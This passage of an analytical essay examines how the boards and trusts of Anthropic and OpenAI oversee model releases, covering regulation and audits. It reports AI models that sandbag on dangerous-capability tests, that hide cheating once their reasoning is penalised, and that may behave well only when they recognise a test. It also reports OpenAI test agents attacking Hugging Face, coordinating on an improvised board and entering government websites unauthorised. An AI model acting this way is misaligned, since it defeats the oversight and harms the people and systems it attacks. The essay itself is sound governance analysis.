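The trust gained new powers in April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). Trustees can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief them regularly. But trustees who have to approve a report might vote before the reviewers have finished reading it. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to work towards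 having the review done before the vote.

### How far the trust controls Anthropic's board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust still influences releases mainly by choosing directors, as its designers intended. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the company's outside lawyers described a group of experts who would gain the power over time to elect most of the board. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to be properly accountable at "key junctures", when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company.

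Because the trust elects and removes four of the seven directors, those four have some protection from management. Dario Amodei can't dismiss Narasimhan for objecting to a release. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by loops, so a trustee in a long fight with the company would need the support of fellow trustees every year, but not of executives.

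The trust has less control over one of its four seats, the "designated" seat. When it picks a director for that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to ifeng.com's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The trust therefore fills three seats freely, and the founders' votes can fill three more. If the two sides disagreed over the designated seat, the employees would decide which of them had a majority. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

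Employees might well be more cautious than shareholders, but many of them also own shares, and in 2023 most of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

For years outsiders could check very little of this. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a translated Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its S-1 four days later.

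The agreement makes it hard for outside shareholders to defend the trust. Sharma found that they can sue to enforce the agreement only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding entity can also enforce it, but the trustees would probably have to defend the trust themselves, because the company and the holding entity are the most likely to oppose it.

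### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI starts from a similar arrangement. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker explains that the chief executive, or someone acting in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The large difference is that a committee of outside directors can block the release.

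The committee's power rests on OpenAI's restructuring agreements of October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions. The most important for releases are these:

- The Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, whereas Anthropic's must weigh shareholders' interests even then.
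- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see the safety information it receives.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

The Foundation must also give written approval for some changes, such as a new company mission or a merger, so managers can't easily escape the arrangement by reorganising the company.

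*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports the view of Zico Kolter, the panel's chair, that OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general largely confirmed powers the panel already had. The agreements still improved on the earlier arrangement, because OpenAI has now promised the attorneys general that it will keep those powers in place. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk is less secure, because the board could amend the policy after only consulting the trust.

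OpenAI has left the limits of the committee's power unclear. Not For Private Gain points out that the committee's right to approve company actions is in a contract that OpenAI has not published, and that OpenAI has never explained what it counts as a matter of "safety and security". If that phrase lets managers treat a launch date as a commercial question, the committee may have no right to approve it, and the directors may have no duty to disregard shareholders' interests. The coalition also wants to see the written resolution in which the Foundation's board set out the committee's authority.

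In September 2026 OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring and omits the committee's power to stop a model. Kolter told O'Brien that his committee could "request delays", but the agreements use the stronger word "require". The difference won't matter while managers comply, but it could matter a great deal the first time they seriously disagree with the committee.

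### The same directors on both boards

Three of the five known members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sit on both of OpenAI's boards. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that for people in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Aprill still prefers the 2025 agreements to earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving away money.

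Some directors seem to see the Foundation roughly that way. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this left out the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so his remark may be less revealing than it sounds.

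The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to find a second director who, like Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board. When the coalition published its criticism in September, OpenAI had not named one. Paul Christiano's later appointment appears to have met the requirement. It also gave the safety committee a second member with no duty to the company's shareholders.

Adding another part-time director does little about the shortage of staff. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promise to supply the Foundation with people and resources, because of that shortage and the lack of a chief executive at the Foundation. Lack of money can't be the reason, since the Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion and it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Ten analysts at $500,000 each would cost $5 million, or 0.5% of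 $1 billion.

In November 2025, Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, who later co-wrote the coalition's criticism, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff, but that the commitments might turn out to be "words on paper". The committee may have help that outsiders don't know about. Aprill said "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little. But if that help comes from OpenAI employees, they report to the people whose work they are checking.

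### A disputed model

Suppose each company has a new model that does very well on tests of dangerous biological knowledge. Managers think their safeguards are strong enough, but several of the company's own experts disagree.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
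| Who hears about it | Board and trust, after the two have approved the Risk Report | Safety and Security Committee, apparently before release |
| Who else must agree | Board and trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Possibly the committee, under its unpublished approval right |
| Who can stop it | The full board | The committee |
| Votes needed to stop it | Four directors, with either six or seven seats filled | Three of five members, if a simple majority decides |

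The empty seat on Anthropic's board could determine whether the model is released. Suppose the trust's three directors want to halt the release and the other three don't. A tied motion normally fails, so the release would go ahead. A fourth director from the trust could have made the vote four to three in favor of halting it.

Suppose the company's case does depend heavily on marginal risk, so that the release needs the board's approval. A tied vote should then block the release, because the board has not approved it. But before Anthropic's listing, the chief executive could break ties, except, as loops notes, when he had a conflict of interest. Having signed the report would probably not count as a conflict, which usually means a personal or financial stake. Dario Amodei could therefore have used a second vote to approve his own decision against the wishes of half the board. It is uncertain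 whether the charter Anthropic adopted for its listing keeps this rule.

The trust would still have to approve the report separately, and Amodei has no vote there. If approval takes a majority of the trustees, any two of the four in office in late October could have blocked it. So the trust is a stronger check than the board in this case, but ordinarily it can only ask for an outside review or change the directors. The model would probably be on sale before a seventh director was appointed, since that could easily take weeks, and longer if the empty seat is the one that can go to an employee vote.

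At OpenAI the committee could act much faster. Altman left it in 2024 and would have no vote, but he sits on the Foundation's full board, which can presumably replace the committee's members. Replacing them during a dispute would be legally risky, and both attorneys general would want an explanation.

The experts who disagreed would have few options. At least 200 Anthropic employees see the complete Risk Report, and any employee can report a breach of the policy. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. But someone who follows the procedure does not breach the policy by approving an assessment that colleagues think is wrong.

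OpenAI's outside directors have a stronger formal right to stop a release than Anthropic's do, though the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust are more independent of the people they would be stopping.

### Models that only the company uses

A model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a board's power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack.

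Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model if it could pose much greater risks than earlier models, either from automating research or from working against its developers' intentions when the stakes are high. Any model that does large-scale research entirely by itself is covered automatically. Once a Risk Report covers an internal model, the board and the trust have the same rights over it as they do over a public model.

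They may have to exercise those rights late. Anthropic can start using a model internally between two Risk Reports, and if it decides that the model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must explain how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. By the time a director reads that explanation, the model may have been in use for months.

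OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also applies to internal models. In May 2026, the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version that largely covers models deployed outside the company. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, but most of the rules on internal models are in the older one, which is harder to enforce.

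The attorneys general gave the Safety and Security Committee oversight of safety in "model development and deployment", which must include training and testing. The committee's power to require safeguards may well cover both. But the agreements are known to specify only one use of that power, which is halting a release. Whether the committee can also halt a test depends on the unpublished contract.

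### Whether directors would use these powers

People who want experienced directors can reply that a power is no use to someone who doesn't know when to use it. Anthropic's trustees may ask for an outside review of any section of a Risk Report, but first they have to suspect that something is wrong with it. A director who has submitted drug applications might ask how many tests the team ran before the one it reported, or what score would have stopped the release. Someone with a different career could have the same vote and read the same report without thinking of either question.

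The little that is known about OpenAI's committee supports this reply. Kolter has testified that the committee delayed releases by asking for more information, as well as by formally requesting delays. A committee can ask for missing data without having a veto, but only if its members notice that the data are missing. Kolter is a professor of machine learning, so his example is more direct evidence for the value of technical knowledge than for that of experience in a regulated industry.

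Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that Anthropic's trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, giving the trustees more power would improve decisions only if they also had good advisers. Frazier, who is more concerned with character than expertise, called choosing trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", since nobody can know beforehand whether they will use their powers against a company that has treated them well.

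The critics have the better argument about what to fix first, because changing a rule is much easier than finding a director with the right career and temperament. Anthropic could change a sentence or two of its policy to let directors see a disputed Risk Report before the chief executive approves it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer formally propose such changes, but the directors can ask for one, since they have the power to dismiss the chief executive. A director from the drug industry may be especially likely to think of this change, having worked with monitoring committees that see data on deaths in a trial before the company's managers do.

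## The cases for AI safety specialists and for outside regulation

Some critics think AI developers' boards need people who understand AI risk more than people who know medicines or banking, because a director who asks the right question about a model must also be able to judge the answer. Others doubt that any board, however well chosen, will reliably restrain its own company.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's trust doesn't look like an AI safety body. His complaint is partly about the future, because he expects the trust to run the company once enough of the founders have left. For now, Anthropic's chief executive is an AI researcher. None of the four trustees in office in late October 2026 had made a career of studying how AI models go wrong, although the S-1 lists AI safety among the expertise expected of trustees.

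### What a specialist might notice

Suppose managers tell a board that a new model completed 3,000 test tasks without trying to get around its restrictions. Narasimhan would probably know how little this proves about rare failures, because drug companies have the same problem with rare side effects. If something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence, which here is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model given a million tasks a day would try to get around its restrictions about 1,000 times a day.

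A specialist would distrust the 1 in 1,000 limit too. The calculation assumes the tests are a fair sample of the model's real work, but a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. Running ten times as many tests would lower the calculated limit to 1 in 10,000 without making the sample any fairer. A specialist would ask how often the model seemed to recognise the tests, and whether the team had built any of them from real customers' requests.

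Tests of dangerous knowledge can mislead in a similar way. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could, when told to, do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. So a model with a low score may lack the knowledge, or may have it and not show it. Testers can check by training a copy of the model on the dangerous task and seeing how far its score rises, but this is expensive and easy to leave out. A low success rate can also mislead, because people can try more than once. If a model succeeds 2 per cent of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success.

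A specialist may also recognise when a fix hides a problem instead of solving it. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that cheated on programming tasks and wrote about cheating in its reasoning. When they penalised that reasoning, the model learned to hide its intentions and still cheated often. A chart for the board would have shown fewer detected incidents. Drug executives are familiar with this kind of mistake from torcetrapib, which improved patients' cholesterol while more of them died. But to recognise the same mistake here, they would have to know how the model was trained.

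### Paul Christiano at OpenAI

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in giving specialists positions where they can act. In September 2026 Christiano joined Kolter on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The OpenAI Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

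In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, but cautioned that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. Taken literally, the figures imply a risk of about 6 per cent a year in the second and third years.

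The harm Christiano fears could happen before any release. If AI takes over AI research, each improvement makes the automated researchers better, so progress could become extremely fast. Developers also train their agents to earn as much reward as they can, and an agent trained that way might learn to seek power or hide what it has done. A committee that only reviewed releases would miss this. Christiano includes slowing development in his list of things developers can do.

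### A small field

One reply is that specialists often come from the same small community as the staff they oversee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, which sells security testing for AI models. Shared assumptions may be a bigger problem than friendships. People who join AI companies to make them safer have usually accepted that careful companies should build very powerful AI before careless ones do, and an outsider might want a board to question that.

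Expertise also did not prevent the Hugging Face attack. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed as early as May that agents from separate test environments were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but nobody understood the significance. OpenAI did not run its monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, on the evaluations involved. The company employs some of the world's leading specialists, so it probably lacked something else, such as time or a person whose job was to be suspicious.

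Still, oversight can be independent even in a small field. Members of a drug trial's monitoring committee may well have trained with the doctors running the trial, because few people know a given disease well. The drug industry accepts such ties but is stricter about financial ones. Christiano's statement also doesn't read like the work of someone reluctant to upset old colleagues. AI companies should probably appoint both kinds of director, because a drug executive can ask which test result would have stopped a release, and a specialist can say whether the test could have produced that result.

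### Why a good board may not be enough

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were two of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 and then lost their seats. They argued in The Economist the following year that governments had to regulate AI companies because the companies' own governance would not withstand commercial pressure. Toner told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

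Toner's argument does not depend on anyone behaving badly. Developers need billions of dollars from investors, compete for researchers who want to work at whichever company is ahead, and have no agreed measure of how much testing is enough. A company with a firm launch date and no firm safety standard tends to keep to the date. In some companies, Toner said, the date determined how much safety work staff could fit in before launch. A drug company can't launch a drug until the regulator is satisfied, but having Narasimhan on its board doesn't place Anthropic under that constraint.

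Altman's dismissal is imperfect evidence for this. Stokel-Walker notes that, according to an independent review, the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they were worried about safety. But the directors still lost a dispute over whether they could trust their chief executive, and judging that is one of a board's most basic jobs. A board that can't win that dispute seems unlikely to win one over delaying a product.

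Competition is a problem that no single board can solve. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it thinks the rest of its ideas about pacing must apply to the whole industry. The filing also claims, in his summary, that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves AI that improves itself. A director who believed all this could think the pace was dangerous and still vote against slowing down alone. Christiano thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination.

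Other critics focus more on who has the right to decide. Altman recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. fathomai, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, argues that private companies have indispensable technical knowledge but that only government can give the public a say in which risks to accept. Appointing better directors would not answer this objection, because the public doesn't elect them either.

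Regulation may not come soon, which makes it hard to rely on. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and that Congress is at an impasse. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed a voluntary agreement with Trump. It calls for independent audits and for an independent board-level committee to review reports on each company's controls. The White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement.

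Görgen (2026) complains in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the agreement hands the audits to the companies' own boards and that no public authority receives the reports. Two weeks later, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings had exposed the risks of self-policing. If Görgen is right about the reports, the agreement makes the choice of directors more important, because a bad report may go no further than the board committee.

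### Whether distinguished directors mainly reassure

A harsher charge is that distinguished directors serve mainly to reassure investors and officials. Critics have made similar charges about other parts of AI governance. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls the use of public benefit corporations "ethics-washing" that helps AI companies avoid closer oversight. Aronoff (2026) argues in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their moral character instead of regulation. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) interprets Christiano's appointment as a very political signal, given that it came amid criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

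Neither the timing of an appointment nor the director's sincerity is enough to show whether an outside director changes safety decisions. A company that recruits well-known directors before a listing may want to impress investors, but it may also have real problems for them to solve. A director can also join for excellent reasons and still have no effect.

Looking at what happens after a director joins is more useful. If the charge is true, directors should tend to lack staff, hear about problems late, and win arguments only when the company loses little by giving in. If it is false, at least a few directors' objections should have made the company miss a launch date or cost it a lot of money. Kolter testified that his committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback. This is weak evidence against the charge, because a company might not bother to resist a three-day delay. We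 would learn much more from knowing the length of each delay and the reason for it.

Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to publish such details in its first annual report on its mission. The coalition also asks what money and staff the committee has, when it learned of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Christiano has similarly said the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

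Reassurance does the most harm when it replaces a better safeguard. An ineffective director may change very little, but one whose reputation persuades legislators that a law is unnecessary could leave the public worse off, even while doing the job conscientiously.

### What current rules require of boards

None of the main AI laws appears to require a director with any particular expertise. But American banking rules require a large bank's risk committee to include at least one member with experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

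The most detailed rules on AI developers' boards are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. That chapter deals with systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, and divides responsibility for it into four jobs:

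- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board in its supervisory role, such as a risk committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership, which means actually managing the risk, belongs to senior executives.
- Support and monitoring belong to at least one executive who does not also run the research or products that create the risk.
- Assurance belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the overseeing body whether the company's processes are adequate.

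Boards must also ensure that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's apparent failure to give its safety committee any staff could therefore interest the European Commission as well as two attorneys general. But the Code does not itself empower the overseeing committee to stop releases, nor does it specify what the committee's members should know.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much less specific. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes the internal governance practices it uses to make sure staff follow the framework. The company chooses those practices and does not have to set up a board committee. The law may help directors more by requiring developers to give their safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers. Developers must share these reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors,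 except anyone a report accuses, so directors should see some information that managers did not select.

This rule may already have applied at OpenAI. Duball cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. If any of those employees used the anonymous channel, OpenAI's directors should have received the warning, but it is not publicly known whether any of them used it.

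New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to follow California's approach closely, so it also leaves the design of internal governance mostly to the company. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks. Both laws require disclosure, but neither lets regulators halt a release, as Just Security points out. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

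Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

### How an audit could help a director

Part-time directors rarely have the time or skill to test an AI model themselves. Auditors can test it, but they lack the directors' power to make the company act on what they find. An August 2026 article in Fortune argued that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, already have much of the necessary expertise, but that there is no system that requires and rewards independent evaluation.

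Financial auditing shows that it matters who hires the auditor. Enron's audit committee was chaired by an accounting professor who had been dean of Stanford's business school, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep managers happy. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. In 2002 Congress made the audit committees of listed companies responsible for choosing, paying and overseeing their auditors, and restricted the other work that auditors could sell to those companies.

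An AI developer's safety committee could likewise choose the evaluators, agree with them on what to test, and receive their draft directly. A director like Narasimhan could then ask them whether a clean result meant anything. The evaluators would need checking too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and her own firm sells such assessments.

Annual audits of the kind Illinois requires will probably be more useful for checking whether a company followed its rules than for stopping a particular release. A developer that releases a significant model every month could release eleven more before the next audit. If a release were disputed, the committee would have to call the evaluators in early.

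### Four questions that divide the views

A company could have experienced directors, stronger board powers, AI specialists and outside regulation all at once. But reformers have limited time and political influence, so it matters which of these would do the most good. The disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. Have directors altered decisions at AI developers? If boards have delayed or withheld models at real cost to their companies, Toner's view is too pessimistic. If they have only approved what managers proposed, the charge of reassurance looks much stronger.
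2. Does relevant expertise improve safety elsewhere? Hospitals, medical device companies and banks have had expert directors for long enough to study. A clear benefit would support appointments like Narasimhan's, but it would matter whether it came from knowing the product or from knowing how to deal with a regulator.
3. Why do expert boards fail? If their members mostly lacked information or authority, better rules inside the company should help. If they knew about the danger and still did nothing, the case for an outside authority is stronger.
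4. What does pressure from shareholders do? Directors who cared about safety in a private company might hold to their judgement after a listing, or they might gradually come to see delays as the market does. The more they change, the less a company can rely on having chosen the right people at the start.

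## What boards at AI developers have done about safety

A director can sit on a board while the company makes a careful decision and have had nothing to do with it. To say that a director changed a safety decision, three things have to be true:

- The director knew about the decision before it took effect.
- The director disagreed with management, or asked for something that management had not offered.
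- The company did something different as a result.

Suppose managers plan to release a model on a Monday. A director who first hears of the release on Tuesday fails the test, even if it alarms them. A director who reads the evaluation results on the Friday before and approves them was informed but didn't change the decision. If the director instead asks that Friday for more results, which delays the release by two weeks, they have changed the decision, even if the new results are fine. The change doesn't have to be wise to count, so a director who talked managers out of a delay would also pass.

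The test misses two kinds of influence. Managers who expect a committee to refuse a model may fix or shelve it before the committee sees it. A board can also support a cautious chief executive whom investors are pressing to move faster. Both probably happen, but outsiders can't distinguish either from a board doing nothing.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They clearly changed who ran the company, at least for the four days before Altman returned, but that is different from stopping a model.

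The law firm WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents in an independent review and found that OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety or the pace of development. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI before Altman returned, also said the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety.

Toner's account makes the board's distrust of Altman harder to separate from safety. She said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Directors can't oversee safety reviews if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them about those reviews. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, responded by citing WilmerHale's findings.

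In the 2026 trial of Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, asked the court to undo its conversion into a for-profit company. Former directors testified that they had removed Altman over honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer when Altman was removed, testified that he said OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. She testified that this was untrue.

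The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced eleven days before its board dismissed Altman. Musk's lawyer asked Schizer, a governance expert, to assume that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct, Piedmont Exedra reported. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Neither Schizer's answer nor the verdict settles whether the model had a safety review, because he was answering a hypothetical question and the jury was deciding Musk's claims about the charity.

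Murati's testimony, if accurate, supports the view that the information directors receive matters more than their professional background. Several of the 2023 directors worried a great deal about AI risk, yet a model may have bypassed its review during their tenure. None of them had worked in a regulated industry. A drug executive would have known no more than they did about a skipped review, but might have insisted earlier on seeing a signed clearance for every model.

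Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a director with that background, joined OpenAI's board in March 2024, two months before the company released GPT-4o. The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of that model into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners. Someone from Genentech might object to fixing a launch date before the tests are finished, but it is unclear whether managers told the board about the schedule. The episode shows only that having such a director on the board did not prevent a rushed test.

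### Zico Kolter's testimony

The best evidence that outside directors have changed releases comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In November 2025 he would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or altered a release, because its proceedings were confidential. On 12 May 2026, under oath in the Musk trial, he said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, which delayed the model, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes.

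This case meets the test for the committee, but not for any one director. The committee held a final review, so it knew about the release beforehand. It made a request, and the model came out later than managers had planned.

Kolter's testimony helped OpenAI, because Musk's case depended partly on the nonprofit having lost control of the business. Kolter is very unlikely to have invented two delays under oath, but if they were short, he had little reason to volunteer that. His "sort of" may mean only that the committee has no standard form for such requests, or it may mean that the requests were closer to suggestions.

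Kolter did not name the models, and the public does not know how long the delays lasted, what worried the committee, or whether OpenAI changed the models in the meantime. One of them may have been gpt-oss, a model that users could download and run themselves. Altman postponed it in July 2025 to allow more safety tests, explaining that OpenAI could not take the model back once people had it. He did not mention the committee, so its involvement in that delay is a guess.

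It is also unclear which members pressed for the delays. The committee still had only four members in November 2025, probably the same four as in September 2024, and none had experience in a regulated industry. Vince, Vélez and Christiano all joined OpenAI's boards after Kolter testified.

The clearest known case of outside directors changing release decisions probably involves a machine learning professor, a technology executive, a lawyer and a retired general. This counts somewhat against the claim that AI developers need directors from regulated industries. Such directors might still have done better, since a former drug executive, for example, might have asked for more delays or longer ones.

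The committee managed this despite at least one financial conflict of interest. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, says D'Angelo held equity in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Someone with a stake in a supplier gains when OpenAI grows, and so has a reason to dislike delays. The assessment also says that the committee "technically exists on paper". There is good reason to doubt its claim that the committee does nothing, because Kolter's testimony suggests otherwise, but it is right to question whether a few part-time directors can do the job without staff.

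OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could clear up much of this, but the company had not published it when Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and gone to the police, according to Not For Private Gain.

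The most important decision was to continue testing despite the warning signs in May and June. The tests continued, so no director changed that decision, whether or not the safety committee knew about the signs.

According to California's lawsuit, Xinhua reports, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If the committee had heard only about those, it would have missed at least 53, or about two-thirds. OpenAI may well have told its directors more than it told the public.

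California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November, a year after negotiating the agreement that protects the committee's powers. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models "without proper oversight" and of breaking its own internal policies. No court has yet tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

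### OpenAI slows down

In August, after the attack, OpenAI slowed some of its most advanced training runs so that work on safeguards could catch up, according to its newsletter. It also paused many training and testing jobs until staff could move them to more secure systems. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI gave its Astra model the highest danger rating for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra within two weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that the company had not published the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

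The safety committee had the power to halt that release and evidently did not use it. Its members may have seen unpublished assessments and found them convincing. They may also have asked for changes that outsiders can't see, or had too little time to object.

In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. On 28 September it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns the company's researchers had raised and does not mention the committee.

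Christiano had joined the committee 19 days earlier. He may have pressed for the delay, but there is no sign that he had to overcome any resistance. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman had told the council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down and that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable. Christiano's case therefore does not pass the test, because he would have been agreeing with a chief executive who had already committed to slowing down.

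The committee might still have contributed. Its request for more data could have revealed the researchers' concerns, and managers may also have expected it to object. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, so the members were presumably paying close attention by September, but overseeing an investigation is different from deciding to withhold a model.

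If researchers were the reason OpenAI held the model back, the company's directors depend heavily on researchers being willing to speak. In October the company defended its dismissal of several safety researchers for an alleged breach of trust. The researchers said the dismissals would make others afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. A board is well placed to protect such researchers, and doing so might improve safety more than another formal request for a delay.

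### Anthropic

Anthropic made three of its most important safety decisions of 2026 within about six weeks, just before Vas Narasimhan joined the board.

| Decision | When | Chris Liddell on the board (joined 13 February) | Vas Narasimhan on the board (joined 14 April) |
|---|---|---|---|
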